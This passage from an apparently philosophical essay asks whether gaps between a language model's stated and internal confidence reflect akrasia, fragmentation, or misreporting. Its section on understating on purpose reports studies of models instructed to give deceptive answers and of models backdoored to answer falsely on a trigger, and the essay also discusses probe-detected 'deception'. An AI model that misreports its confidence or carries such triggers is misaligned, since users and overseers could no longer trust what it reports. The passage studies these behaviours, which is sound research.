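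Another argument for fragmentation carries over poorly to language models. When people guess what share of the world's airports are in the United States and later guess again, the average of their two guesses tends to be more accurate than either guess. Bendaña and Mandelbaum think the guesses draw on different fragments. But averaging two random samples from a single probability distribution also tends to reduce error, so a language model could show the same effect without fragments.

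### Norby's objection

In *Against fragmentation* (2014), Norby argues that fragments are unlikely to be psychologically real and that they explain nothing. His example is Magellan, who has inconsistent beliefs about two streets and, like Lewis, never brings all of these beliefs to mind at once.

If Magellan's fragments are real, they should correspond to divisions that psychologists have found in memory. Norby doubts that they do. Evidence suggests, for instance, that people store knowledge of animals and knowledge of tools in separate systems. But a picture of an octopus can remind someone of facts about octopuses without reminding them of facts about spiders, even though both belong to the animal system. A person could therefore believe that octopuses have eight legs, that octopuses aren't arachnids, and that all eight-legged creatures are arachnids, without noticing the conflict. These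 beliefs would have to be in different fragments despite belonging to the same memory system. Recall also depends on cues, rehearsal and how recently the person last recalled the memory, all of which can vary from one memory to the next.

A defender could give up the claim about memory and treat fragments as a useful model. The model would then need a law connecting belief to behaviour, such as "If you believe something and the fragment containing that belief is active, you will be disposed to act as if it is true." Norby replies that an active fragment is just one that is guiding behaviour, so the law means only that people are disposed to act as if something is true when they are disposed to act that way. A defender could make the law informative by listing the actual conditions, discovered by experiment, in which people use each belief. But then all the predictions would come from the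 list, and the fragments would add nothing.

A weaker law avoids this circularity by requiring only that people act on their beliefs in some circumstances. Norby objects that this law counts too much as belief, because acceptance also satisfies it. If you tell me that the man with the gold tooth stole your hat, I may accept your description to keep the conversation moving, although I know the tooth isn't gold. Norby thinks that beliefs differ from acceptance because they guide people across a wide range of circumstances, and that fragmentation removes this difference.

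The Astana table is open to both complaints. It has four credences for four behaviours, and if the model had taken the bet, we could have written 0.95 in the third row. Egan acknowledges that a theorist with enough freedom to vary the fragments can fit any behaviour. The model might also name Astana only because it accepts that answer for the purposes of a quiz, in which case the first row wouldn't describe a belief.

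### Identifying fragments independently

A defender can reply that fragments explain behaviour if we can identify them independently of the behaviour they explain. Elga and Rayo partly meet this condition by limiting how finely a table can divide situations. Its rows should be fine enough to capture most of a person's rational dispositions but coarse enough to describe them systematically. A table for the Astana model should therefore cover capitals in general. Researchers could fill it in using half the world's capitals and check its predictions on the rest. This would make the table falsifiable, though Norby could still call it a summary of behaviour.

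Bendaña and Mandelbaum propose rules for which fragment a person will use. A new environment opens a new fragment, and returning to that environment reopens it. If nothing in the situation matches a fragment, people tend to use the most recently active one, and otherwise the largest. Bendaña and Mandelbaum admit that these rules are speculative, but the rules let us predict what someone will recall based on where they learned it, without first observing which answer they give.

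Researchers have more options with a neural network, because they can read and change its activations. Suppose probes found one representation of confidence in "Astana" while the model was naming the capital and a different one while it was rating its answer. To check whether the model uses both, the researchers would have to steer each one separately. If the table above is right, changing the first should affect naming and looking up, and changing the second should affect rating and betting. They could then predict the model's behavior on a task they hadn't tested, such as whether it would correct a user who said the capital was Almaty.

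Researchers can identify a mechanism in a network even when the network's answers don't reveal it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes research on syllogisms in which a circuit correctly processed an argument's logical form, but mechanisms that responded to the argument's subject matter outweighed it. However, two circuits could draw on the same stored belief, so a circuit does not by itself count as a fragment.

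That may not matter to everyone. Lewis suggested that either storage or use could keep fragments apart, and Bendaña and Mandelbaum see no important difference between two separate stores and a single store of which only half is accessible at any time. By their standard, a model that stored "Astana" in one place but couldn't use it when rating its answer would still be fragmented.

### One concept learned in several forms

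Researchers can also control what a network learns. Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, tested whether language models recognise the same material in different forms. They encoded ordinary web text in up to eight artificial vocabularies. For example, "apple" might be token 500 in the first vocabulary and token 16,884 in the second. The vocabularies had the same statistical structure, but the model had no information at the start of training about which tokens matched. A model that identified the matches could learn the structure of English once and use it for every vocabulary.

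The models mostly failed to do this. With the training text split evenly between eight vocabularies, a 42-million-parameter model needed five times as many training steps to reach the same prediction error as with a single vocabulary. Final error also rose with the number of vocabularies in models from 1.1 million to about 1 billion parameters, which suggests that duplicate representations used up the models' limited capacity. When Howe and Wingate filled a second vocabulary with random tokens instead of language, the loss in performance disappeared.

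A shared representation was possible, because the penalty for learning separately also disappeared when matching tokens started training with identical internal values. Ordinary training didn't produce one. Training the models on the same passage in two vocabularies, one after the other, usually didn't help either. The models learned to translate almost perfectly, but the penalty generally remained. Translation helped substantially with eight vocabularies, but in the billion-parameter model this required half the training data to be translations. With two vocabularies, it didn't help at all. So a network can learn that two forms correspond and still fail to combine what it has learned from them.

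This approach partly answers Norby, because it doesn't infer fragments from inconsistent answers. Howe and Wingate propose comparing a normally trained model with two others, one that has a separate vocabulary for each form and one that sees only one form. If the normal model learns no more efficiently than the one with separate vocabularies, it probably shares little between the forms. The evidence for duplicate representations is still largely indirect, since it comes from the speed and limits of learning.

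Howe and Wingate also tested a more natural case, using facts about 15,000 invented people. Each fact appeared in a short biography and in a question with its answer. A 35-million-parameter model trained only on the biographies completed 83.8% of the facts in them. Training on both formats reduced this to 18.8%, although the model answered nearly all the questions correctly. An access table for this model would list almost every fact in the row for questions but fewer than a fifth in the row for biographies. With separate vocabularies for the two formats, biography accuracy was 51.5%, so sharing a vocabulary had lowered it. Howe and Wingate attribute this to the two formats competing for the model's capacity.

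The Astana model uses the same token for "Astana" whether it is naming the capital or rating its answer, so it has a cue that the artificial vocabularies removed. The biography experiment shows that shared words don't guarantee shared access to a fact. But it tested whether a model could recall a fact in two formats, and a model could store a fact twice without having different credences in it. Finding out whether the credences differ requires experiments on the confidence signals themselves.

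The strongest results also come from small models, and Howe and Wingate ran most of their experiments only once per condition. They acknowledge that compartmentalization might disappear in larger models. When they trained models of 87 to 620 million parameters on English and Chinese, the models shared little between the languages early in training, but the larger ones weren't trained enough to support conclusions about scale.

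Howe and Wingate cite other researchers' findings on larger models. Frontier models have recalled facts in a Wikipedia-like passage that they couldn't recall when asked a question. Models that learn "A is B" can also fail to infer "B is A", much as Jack can go from a name to an apartment but not back. In these cases, though, the evidence for fragments is the failure of recall that the fragments would have to explain, so Norby's objection still applies.

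## Whether fragmentation replaces akrasia or explains it

A model could be both akratic and fragmented. Fragmentation could explain how akrasia happens, with the belief in one part of the model and the judgement against it in another. But it might also make akrasia unnecessary as an explanation. If the model's confidence in "Astana" and its doubt come from information it uses for separate tasks, the model may never go against its own judgement.

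The philosopher Daniel Greco has used fragmentation in both ways. In *A puzzle about epistemic akrasia* (2014), he used it to explain what akrasia is and why it is always irrational. In a 2019 chapter, *Fragmentation and Higher-Order Evidence*, he used it to redescribe cases where akrasia had seemed rational, so that nobody needs to be akratic in them.

### A puzzle about justified mistakes

Akrasia seems obviously irrational, since anyone who judges that they shouldn't believe something ought to stop believing it. Greco points out that if it is always irrational, nobody can have a certain kind of justified false belief about what they ought to believe. That would be strange, because justified false beliefs seem possible on any other subject.

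Suppose a student has read several reliable books that name Astana as the capital of Kazakhstan. A trusted teacher wrongly tells her that the books are too old to settle the question, and she concludes that she ought not to believe them. Suppose also that her conclusion is justified but false. Because it is false, she is still justified in believing that the capital is Astana. Holding both beliefs makes her akratic, yet she is justified in each, so akrasia is sometimes rational. Someone who thinks akrasia is always irrational can reply that the teacher's warning changes what she ought to believe, which makes her conclusion true. But this reply would have to work in every such case, however misleading the warning.

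### Two kinds of belief

Greco asks what sort of psychological state akrasia is. The main example, which Miranda quotes, is a gambler playing roulette. After ten blacks in a row, she is disposed to bet on red, but if she first reminds herself that earlier spins don't affect the next one, she bets in line with the true odds. Greco thinks she has two beliefs. A non-linguistic system produces the belief that red is now more likely, which guides her bets, and a linguistic system produces the belief that it isn't, which she expresses when she talks to herself.

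Greco admits that this gambler isn't an obvious case of akrasia. A clearer case would be a gambler who reminds herself of the odds and bets on red anyway, because her non-linguistic system has more influence on what she does.

The division comes from Allan Gibbard's account of weakness of will, in which a motivational system that people share with animals conflicts with one that works through norms stated in language. Greco extends the division from action to belief, and so provides the kind of psychological mechanism that Miranda finds missing from Borgoni and Luthra's account.

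### One subject matter

A conflict between two systems isn't enough to make akrasia irrational, so Greco borrows an idea from moral philosophy called expressivism. Expressivists hold that "Stealing is wrong" expresses an attitude, such as disapproval, and doesn't describe a moral fact. Greco suggests something similar for claims about evidence. On this view, "My evidence supports the claim that the capital is Astana" has the same subject matter as "The capital is Astana". The difference is that a particular kind of psychological system, such as the linguistic one, produces or maintains the belief about evidence.

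If so, an akratic person has two conflicting beliefs about one subject, as the gambler does about the wheel. Greco concludes that akrasia is irrational because it is a form of inconsistency, though the talk of evidence disguises this. Greco concedes that fragmentation alone doesn't settle whether akrasia is ever rational. But if akrasia is fragmentation, its defenders could not reply that the two beliefs are consistent because they are about different things.

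Expressivism has trouble with negation. "My evidence doesn't support Astana" can hardly express the belief that the capital is Astana, and it also differs from "The capital isn't Astana". Greco separates such beliefs by the attitudes they rule out. Believing that the evidence doesn't support Astana rules out believing that the capital is Astana but allows suspending judgement, while believing that the capital isn't Astana rules out both.

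Justified false beliefs need explaining too. Suppose you believe that your car is in your garage, but a thief has taken it. Your belief is false, yet you ought to have it. If the claim that you ought to have it were only about where the car is, it is hard to see how that claim could be right when the belief is wrong. Greco answers that calling your belief justified means accepting a kind of conditional plan to believe the same thing if one had only your information. The thief can accept that plan and still know that the garage is empty. When you judge your own present beliefs, the plan covers the information you already have, so a conflict between your judgment and your belief is still an inconsistency.

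Miranda finds neither answer satisfactory. Which attitudes a belief rules out normally depends on its content, so two beliefs with the same content should rule out the same attitudes. Miranda also asks why a conditional plan could excuse the thief's two verdicts but not an akratic person's.

The dispute affects how we classify the Astana model. If the gambler's verbal belief about the wheel can also be her judgement that she shouldn't expect red, then a verbal "60%" for Astana could also be a judgement that 0.95 is too high. Almost any conflict between a model's words and its internal confidence would count as akratic. If we reject expressivism, we can still distinguish doubting that the capital is Astana from doubting one's evidence for it, as Owens does. Miranda's point about content is a good reason to keep that distinction.

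One can reject expressivism and still keep the two systems. In a seminar on *Epistemic Akrasia and the Nature of Mental Fragments* (2023), Miranda kept fragmentation but distinguished the systems by the constraints under which they form beliefs. Explicit reasoning would be one system and quick rules of thumb another.

### Akrasia within the linguistic system

Timothy Kearl (2020) raised a different objection to Greco, which Miranda sets out. In the example, Smith believes that it is rational to believe some claim. Jones, an expert, tells him that this belief about rationality is itself irrational. Smith accepts this but keeps the belief. He therefore holds a belief that he thinks he shouldn't hold, which looks like akrasia. Both beliefs are about what is rational, so the linguistic system must have produced both, and a conflict between systems can't explain the akrasia.

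Someone could reply that Smith is merely inconsistent. Kearl thinks this ignores the different ways in which Smith believes the two things, and offers two revisions of Greco's account to accommodate them:

- "Linguistic" and "non-linguistic" could each refer to a group of systems, in which case two linguistic systems could conflict.
- Ways of believing could depend on a person's context and goals as well as on the structure of their brain.

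The revision based on context and goals is close to Elga and Rayo's access tables, which also assign information to tasks.

Kearl also has to show that beliefs about beliefs affect what people do. The example is a game in which two players take turns taking either two coins, which ends the game, or one coin, which gives the other player a turn. According to game theory, the first player should take two coins immediately if both players are rational, know that they both are, know that they both know it, and so on. Real players almost never do this, plausibly because they lack some of the required knowledge about each other's knowledge. So what a player should do can depend on several levels of beliefs about beliefs.

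Miranda thinks Kearl's case calls for improving Greco's account but doesn't refute it. Greco never offered a strict definition of akrasia, and wrote that "not much rests" on the linguistic division. The account allows any two psychological subsystems, as long as each deserves to be called a belief system. Miranda also objects that adding subsystems doesn't guarantee different ways of believing, since two subsystems could produce the same kind of belief. We would need some independent way to tell the subsystems apart, and Norby raises the same problem for fragments in general.

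The labels matter more for a language model than for a person, because the model's answer and its rating are both text from one network. The 0.95 is itself the probability of a word. If akrasia required a non-linguistic system, it would be hard to find one in a model. Miranda's division is easier to apply, since a model can either name a capital immediately or reason about it in writing first.

### Fragmentation in place of akrasia

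In the 2019 chapter, Greco argues that evidence, like belief, can be available for some purposes and not others. One example is a clock with no markings, whose single hand can point in 60 directions and is pointing to 53. A woman who quickly reaches out to touch the hand ten times always lands between 52 and 54. When asked whether she ever touched a position below 52, she says that she might have, because she can't tell exactly where the hand is. She can use information when she reaches that she can't use when she answers, and there is nothing irrational about this.

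Under Greco's Fixed Purpose rule, the evidence available for a single purpose never supports both a claim and the view that this evidence doesn't support the claim. The evidence someone has available for talking can still leave them unsure, or even mistaken, about what their evidence for reaching supports. If the rule is correct, evidence never makes akrasia rational.

Disagreement is a harder test for the rule. A juror hears complicated evidence and correctly concludes that the accused was at fault, then learns that other jurors, who seem just as sensible, disagree. The trial evidence still seems to support her verdict, but the disagreement gives her reason to doubt that it does. Greco replies that she might remember each piece of evidence, such as whether the accused drove a sedan, but be unable to use all of it together to decide who was at fault. In deciding that, she may be able to use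 only the facts that she was inclined to blame the accused, that the others weren't, and that none of them is better placed to judge. Those facts support suspending judgement, so if she does, she isn't akratic.

This reply works only if the evidence is too complicated to use all at once. Greco admits that a simpler case is much harder to handle. Someone sees wet streets and infers that it has rained, then learns that they have taken a drug that makes them very bad at evaluating evidence. The inference from wet streets to rain is so short that it is hard to see how the evidence could be unavailable. Greco is unsure what the person should believe and sets the case aside.

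A speaker at Oxford's Ockham Society (2023) argued that fragmentation also fails to solve the problem in the main cases of peer disagreement and misleading higher-order evidence, and only postpones the question of what higher-order evidence should do to the original belief. This seems right whenever the original and higher-order evidence are available together. If the juror could follow every step from the trial evidence to her verdict, she would still have to decide how much weight to give the other jurors' opinions, and dividing her mind into parts wouldn't help her do that.

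Sophie Horowitz's story about a detective called Sam, which Miranda retells, makes the difficulty clearer. After working through the night, Sam correctly concludes from his evidence that Lucy stole some jewels. His partner reminds him that his late-night reasoning was sloppy nine of the last ten times. Sam accepts that his evidence probably doesn't support Lucy's guilt, but he still believes she is guilty. He offers odds of 9 to 1 that Lucy is the thief, which makes sense only if he is at least 90% confident. He would offer only 1 to 9 that the evidence points to her. When his partner asks him to explain, he admits that he shouldn't be so confident, then insists that Lucy is the thief.

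Sam can discuss both attitudes in one conversation, and he sees that they conflict. Nothing in the story suggests that either is unavailable to him, so he seems to be akratic without being fragmented. Horowitz thinks Sam's strange bets show that such a state is irrational. David Christensen argues in *Epistemic Akrasia: No Apology Required* (2022) that akrasia is sometimes rational, and that when an akratic state is irrational, something other than the akrasia itself makes it so.

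### Sorting the Astana cases

The same answer and rating could come from three different states of the Astana model, if we assume each state belongs to a single agent.

| What happens in the model | Fragmented? | Akratic? |
|---|---|---|
| The information it uses to name capitals gives Astana a credence of 0.95. The information it uses for ratings gives Astana 0.60. | Yes | No |
| It relies on Astana when planning a delivery. Using separate information, it judges that it isn't justified in believing this, but the judgement can't affect the planning. | Yes | Yes |
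| In one piece of reasoning, it considers its grounds for Astana and its reasons for doubt. It judges that it shouldn't believe that the capital is Astana, but still believes it. | No | Yes |

A model that is only fragmented has two credences about Kazakhstan, and neither fragment includes a judgment about the other. Lewis was in the same position before he compared his beliefs about the street and the railway.

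A model that is both fragmented and akratic is more like the gambler who reminds herself of the odds and still bets on red. Her judgement is active when she bets, but the system that controls her betting can't use it as a reason. A model might be in this state if it named Astana by quick recall, then reasoned in writing about renamed cities and decided its evidence was too weak, but still answered the same way the next time it relied on recall.

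To test whether an akratic model is also fragmented, researchers could try letting its self-assessment draw on its internal confidence. If the self-assessment of Agolli's imaginary software agent could also use the internal signal, for example, it would rate the conclusions with that signal as probably sound, and the agent might no longer have a reason to reject them. If a real model's doubt faded in this way, the model would probably have been fragmented. If the doubt remained and the model kept its belief anyway, it would be more like Sam.

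Letting the Astana model read its own answer wouldn't be enough, because when it writes its rating, the text contains the word "Astana" but not the 0.95 probability the model gave it. The rating can reflect that probability only if the model recovers it from its activations. Researchers could put the number in the prompt, but this wouldn't explain why the model had been so confident, and the model might just change its rating to match.

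A mismatch is fragmented if no single process of reasoning has access to the doubt, the confidence and the information behind them together. It is then also akratic only if the doubt is a judgement that the belief is unjustified. If one process does have access to all of these together, and the model still believes what it judges it shouldn't, the mismatch is akratic but not fragmented.

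## A single belief, badly reported or badly measured

If the mismatch is due to akrasia or fragmentation, the Astana model has two attitudes. The remaining explanation is that it has only one, and that the mismatch comes from a bad report or a bad measurement of it.

Reporting confidence is a separate task from answering. The model has to turn whatever state lies behind its answer into a phrase or a number, and it can do that badly even if it has only one belief about the answer. Similarly, someone who says "I think it's Astana" to avoid sounding like a know-all may have no doubt that Astana is the capital of Kazakhstan. Measurement adds more error, since stated confidence changes with the format of the question and internal measures disagree with one another. Mismatches would therefore appear even in a model with perfectly unified beliefs, so anyone who posits two attitudes has to find a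 mismatch that these errors can't explain.

If the report is at fault, the cause could be habit, lost information or intent.

### Hedging as a manner of speaking

People hedge for reasons other than doubt. Terranova and colleagues cite the linguist Fraser, who holds that hedges let speakers show how committed they are to a claim. A model might learn when people usually hedge without learning to connect hedges to its own confidence.

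*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) describes a habit of this kind. Kazei asked small models 784 questions about well-known facts, obscure facts, and events after the models' training data ended. Qwen3-1.7B answered every question about obscure facts and got about two thirds of them wrong. All 147 of its refusals were on questions about recent events, and nearly all of those questions named a year. The refusals almost always began "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". Recent dates seem to have triggered the phrase, rather than ignorance of the answer.

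Even when Kazei made the model start its replies with the phrase, on questions it had previously got wrong, only about a third of the replies ended as refusals. In the rest, the model went on to give an answer.

Models with similar accuracy can also differ in how often they refuse to answer. Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B both answered 30–32% of the questions correctly. But of the recent questions they did not answer correctly, Llama refused 97.5% and Qwen refused just over a third.

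But habit explains the stock wording better than it explains why the model hedges on one question about 2025 and not on another. Among the recent questions, a probe on Qwen's activations distinguished upcoming refusals from upcoming wrong answers 9.6 percentage points more accurately than the best predictor based on the question alone, so something in the model besides the date helped determine whether it refused.

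### A route that loses information

The model might instead try to report its credence but lose much of the information in doing so. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, call stated confidence a "lossy channel" for this reason. They tested 30 models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on eight multiple-choice tasks, comparing each model's confidence rating from 0 to 10 with the probability the model gave its chosen option.

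Across individual answers, the correlation averaged only 0.135, where 1 would be a perfect linear relation. Averaging the figures for each combination of model, task and prompt before correlating them raised it to 0.48, mostly because models trained to follow instructions tended to score higher on both measures than base models, which lack that training. Among the instruction-trained models alone, the correlation between the averages was about zero.

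Suppose a model has credences of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95 in three answers. If it rates each one 9 out of 10, a user can't tell which answer it is most confident in. If it rates them 3, 5 and 6, the order is right but every rating is too low. The third answer would then match the Astana answer, with a credence of 0.95 and a stated confidence of 60%. In Zhang and colleagues' data, more varied ratings likewise went with a higher correlation between the two measures but also with larger gaps between them.

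A finer scale should let a model report its credence more precisely. In a small experiment with OpenAI's gpt-4.1-nano, Zhang and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each question and took a vote. Simple majority voting was right 73.1% of the time. Weighting the votes by three verbal levels of confidence raised this to 75.3%, and using ratings from 0 to 10 instead raised it to 78.3%. The ratings contained some useful information, though the experiment doesn't show where it came from.

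The main weakness of the lossy-channel account is that fragmentation also predicts a low correlation between stated confidence and token probability. The correlation could be low because the model misreported a single credence or because it drew its rating from a separate one. Zhang and colleagues describe their analysis as diagnostic, not causal. They also found that irrelevant remarks before the question, such as "Yesterday I talked to my toaster about philosophy," raised stated confidence and weakened its relation to token probability. Information loss alone doesn't explain the increase in stated confidence, so habit probably plays some part as well.

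### Understating on purpose

For a misreport to be deliberate, the model's stated confidence must differ from its internal confidence, and the report must also depend on what the model is trying to achieve. For example, a model that had learned that confident mistakes attract complaints might report 60% confidence to avoid blame while its credence stayed at 0.95.

The closest experiments concern models that claim too much. Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, asked models to rate how likely each answer was to be true and how firmly they could defend it if challenged. Honest speakers usually give similar ratings for both, but a liar can firmly defend a claim they think is false. When the researchers told Qwen3-32B to give false answers in a set of ethical dilemmas, its truth rating fell by 0.813 on a scale from 0 to 1, more than its defensibility rating did.

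They then showed models their own deceptive answers in a new conversation, without the original instructions. The models still rated these answers low for truth. We'd expect this if a model had a single low credence in the claim and had asserted it for some other reason. These ratings also separated deceptive from honest answers well, with AUROCs of up to 0.99 when the instructions called for falsehoods and up to 0.89 when they didn't.

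The ratings are still self-reports, and Asad and colleagues don't treat them as direct evidence of an internal belief. They also tested models that other researchers had trained to answer falsely whenever a prompt contained a trigger, such as an informal greeting. Some of these models rated their false answers as very likely to be true. Asking again in a new conversation can therefore miss a misreport if training has shaped the second report too. The experiments also don't show how often models deliberately claim less than they believe, as the Astana model would have to.

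### Telling the three apart

Each version predicts different changes in the 60%, assuming that the credence behind the answer stays at 0.95.

| Test | Habit | Lost information | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a cue that often comes with hedging, such as a recent date | Stated confidence falls | Little change | Little change, unless the cue alters the model's goal |
| Use a finer scale, or average over several formats | Little change | Stated confidence follows the credence more closely | Stated confidence stays low |
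| Show the model its answer in a new conversation, with no reason to understate | The hedge returns | Little change | Stated confidence rises |

A model could have all three faults at once. An honest model might hedge by habit, use the confidence scale badly, and also be following a developer's instruction to be cautious.

The bet described earlier helps to distinguish a bad report from fragmentation, because a model with a single credence of 0.95 should accept the bet whatever confidence it states. But a model that deliberately understates its confidence might also decline the bet to keep appearing unsure. Researchers would need to offer a choice in which the model gains nothing by appearing unsure.

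### An early classification of disagreements

The idea that models might be lying about what they know goes back to early work with probes. Researchers had noticed that a probe could often judge a statement's truth slightly better than the model's own output could, and some compared this to deception. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, tested that interpretation on two models that are now very old, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. They compared each model's probability for an answer with the output of a linear probe on its final layer, and sorted the disagreements into three main classes:

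- In **confabulation**, the model confidently gives a wrong answer and the probe is unsure.
- In **"deception"**, the model is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right. Liu and colleagues kept the quotation marks because they weren't claiming that the models intended to mislead anyone.
- In **heterogeneity**, the model does better on some kinds of question and the probe does better on others.

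Only cases in the second class look at all like a model knowing the answer and giving a different one. These cases were rare on two of the three question sets. On BoolQ (yes-or-no questions from web searches) and SciQ (science exam questions), the model was right and the probe wrong almost as often as the reverse. Much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration on uncertain answers.

| GPT-J's accuracy (%) | Output | Probe | Weighted average of both |
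|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 61.8 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| SciQ | 84.1 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| CREAK | 50.4 | 71.0 | 71.3 |

"Deception" was common only on CREAK, a set of true and false statements, where the probe also made many confident errors. GPT-J's output on CREAK was no more accurate than chance. Liu and colleagues used one prompt for each experiment and thought better prompts for CREAK probably existed. The model's output may have failed to reflect its internal information only because the prompt was poor.

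Combining the two signals beat the probe alone in four of six comparisons, so the output contained information that the probe had missed. Liu and colleagues attributed most disagreements to different "prediction pathways", but they had built one of the pathways themselves by training the probe. Their results don't show that the model used both, so they aren't clear evidence of fragmentation.

Later work gives more reason to suspect the way researchers read a model's output. In *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) built a simple probe from the average difference between a model's activations for right and wrong answers to 50 questions. They tested 12 models on three sets of knowledge questions. The probe was less accurate than the models' own choice of answer letter in all 36 comparisons, by 3.4 to 26.0 points. But it was more accurate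 than cloze scoring, which compares the probabilities of the answer texts instead of the letters, in 34 of the 36. The same probe could therefore make a model seem to know more or less than it said, depending on how the researchers read its answer.

The exception was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, where the probe beat the output in 11 of 12 models, by as much as 41.3 points. This is the study's best evidence that a model can know something it doesn't express. The advantage disappeared in one of the larger models, Qwen2.5-14B. Armstrong and colleagues think that the outputs of larger models come to match the truth-related information in the answer text.

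Other researchers have questioned whether there is one general signal of truth. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) confirmed in *Language Models Know More Than They Show* that activations contain information about whether an answer is true, but their detectors carried over only between tasks that needed similar skills. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) identified a class of errors whose activations largely overlap with those of right answers. A model may have no hidden doubt about these errors.

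### How often each direction occurs

Counting mismatches in each direction is harder than it sounds. Ghosh and colleagues found 90 cases of excessive hedging and only 9 of performative certainty among 831 answers, using sample agreement as the internal signal. This suggests that models hedge too much ten times as often as they claim too much. Ghosh and colleagues themselves traced the imbalance largely to their cutoff of 0.5, which produced it as follows:

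1. They adjusted stated confidence to match accuracy, separately for each combination of model and question set. The questions were hard (in a nearly identical sample, the models got only 28% right), so the adjusted figures were mostly low.
2. They counted each signal as "high" above 0.5 and "low" below it. In 8 of the 9 combinations, adjusted stated confidence never rose above 0.5.
3. Performative certainty requires high stated confidence, so it was impossible in those 8 combinations.
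4. Excessive hedging remained possible, because sample agreement could still exceed 0.5.

The cutoff also didn't measure the size of the gap. An answer with a stated confidence of 0.48 and an agreement of 0.52 counted as excessive hedging. An answer with a stated confidence of 0.45 and an agreement of 0.10 counted as no mismatch, although its gap was almost nine times as large.

When Ghosh and colleagues instead subtracted sample agreement from stated confidence, the average difference was −0.006, with a standard deviation of 0.114. The positive and negative differences nearly cancelled out.

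However, an average near zero doesn't show that the models' original statements were balanced, because the adjustment had already pulled stated confidence towards average accuracy. Sample agreement was also fairly close to accuracy, so the two averages were bound to be similar. Before the adjustment, most of these models' numerical ratings were 90 or more.

Other studies more often find that stated confidence is too high. Zhang and colleagues found that the calibration error of stated confidence was 0.191 for base models and 0.287 for instruction-trained ones. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) examined hedges that models added without being asked. Models hedged only 24.7% of their wrong answers. They hedged even fewer of their right answers (11.1%), but the wording separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.56.

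The answer format also affects the confidence a model states. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) reports that, in situations that called for uncertainty, a model expressed certainty 14% of the time when it answered in words, 27% when it could abstain, and 80% when it gave a number.

These studies mostly compare stated confidence with accuracy, or with what the situation warrants, rather than with an internal signal. The two comparisons can give opposite results. If a model states 90% confidence, assigns its answers a token probability of 0.99 and is right 60% of the time, it overstates its accuracy but understates its token probability.

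A model whose stated confidence barely changes can be underconfident on easy inputs and overconfident on hard ones. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, asked a small model to identify food in photographs. Its average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 however much Ferdous degraded the images. That was too low for the clean photographs, where it was right 99% of the time, and far too high for the darkest ones, where it was right 22% of the time. Token probability usually separated right answers from wrong ones much better than stated confidence did, but it also barely dropped on the darkest images.

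There is no general rate for mismatches in either direction. Instruction-trained models usually give numerical confidence ratings that are too high for their accuracy. How often stated confidence falls well below an internal signal, as it does in the Astana model, depends on the questions, the format and the signal.

### What a probe measures

A probe raises a more basic problem, because its output may not be the model's confidence at all. Researchers train the probe on labels that mark whether the model's answers are correct, so it predicts the model's success. An outsider can often do the same without knowing how confident the model is. For example, a tennis coach might predict from a player's footwork whether a serve will go in, even though the player has never noticed the footwork and feels sure of every serve.

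Suppose a model always names a country's largest city as its capital, so it confidently answers Sydney for Australia and Istanbul for Turkey. In some group of countries, it is right 40% of the time. A probe that can recognise the group will learn to output about 0.4 for those countries, while the model states 95% and would bet accordingly. The mismatch of 0.55 arises because the probe's output reflects what the researchers know about the model's record, not a doubt that the model has and fails to report.

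*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that confidence estimates from probes on activations were better calibrated than the models' stated confidence, and suggests that the models had encoded confidence without fully expressing it. But training the probes on correctness labels would also produce better calibration if the activations merely contained clues to difficulty.

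Comparisons with outside predictors can show how much of a probe's accuracy comes from such clues. On Kazei's questions, a probe for correctness on Qwen3-1.7B was only 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best predictor based on the question, a difference within the noise. Kazei notes that correctness is a relation between the output and the world, which the model need not represent. On another set of questions, however, the probe's advantage was about 25 points for Llama 3.2 3B and 4 for Qwen, so the objection is much stronger for some models than for others.

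Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, made a stricter comparison by predicting one model's success from a different model's activations. This generally worked about as well as using the model's own activations, partly because the models both succeeded or both failed on 75–80% of questions. On questions that only one model got right, a model's own activations had an advantage of roughly 5% for factual questions and none for mathematics. A model's activations therefore seem to contain some information about its factual answers that the other model's activations lack, but this information accounts for a small part of what a probe can predict.

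Even private information may go unused. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that probes could detect correctness in parts of a model where steering had no effect.

Some probes seem to follow the model's own opinion. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, asked four models whether they believed their answers were correct, then compared wrong answers they had endorsed with right answers they had rejected. A probe that tracked the truth would score the rejected right answers higher. Lu fitted simple probes to correctness labels in one subject, mathematics or films, and tested them in the other. In all eight tests, the probes tended to score the endorsed wrong answers higher, with AUROCs from 0.567 to 0.874.

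Lu's cases were unusual, since they included only confident judgements on questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. But they favour the single-belief account, because the internal signal and the model's later verdict agreed and were wrong together, as we'd expect if both reflected a single belief.

### Checks before calling a mismatch a conflict

Before calling a mismatch a conflict of beliefs, researchers should check whether it persists when the response format changes. If the gap disappears when the model gives its confidence in words instead of a number, there is little left to explain. Researchers should also compare both adjusted and unadjusted figures, and report the size of each gap instead of sorting answers by a cutoff.

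Researchers should then test whether the internal signal reflects the model's own confidence. A probe should predict more than the question's text and another model's activations do. It should also follow the model's judgement when that judgement is wrong. A probe that detects errors the model shows no sign of suspecting is useful for catching mistakes, but it is poor evidence of hidden doubt. The model must also use the signal, as Herrmann and Levinstein require.

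Finally, the researchers should rule out habit, lost information and intent as explanations of the stated confidence. They should also look for choices that no single credence could produce, such as declining the bet while refusing to pay for a lookup. The Astana model's 60% and 0.95 don't pass these checks yet.

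## Whether the two confidence signals are separate inside the model

Researchers have begun to look inside models for the states behind their answers and their stated confidence. If a model has a single credence, one internal state should drive both the token probability and the stated confidence, whereas if the model is fragmented, different states should affect different tasks.

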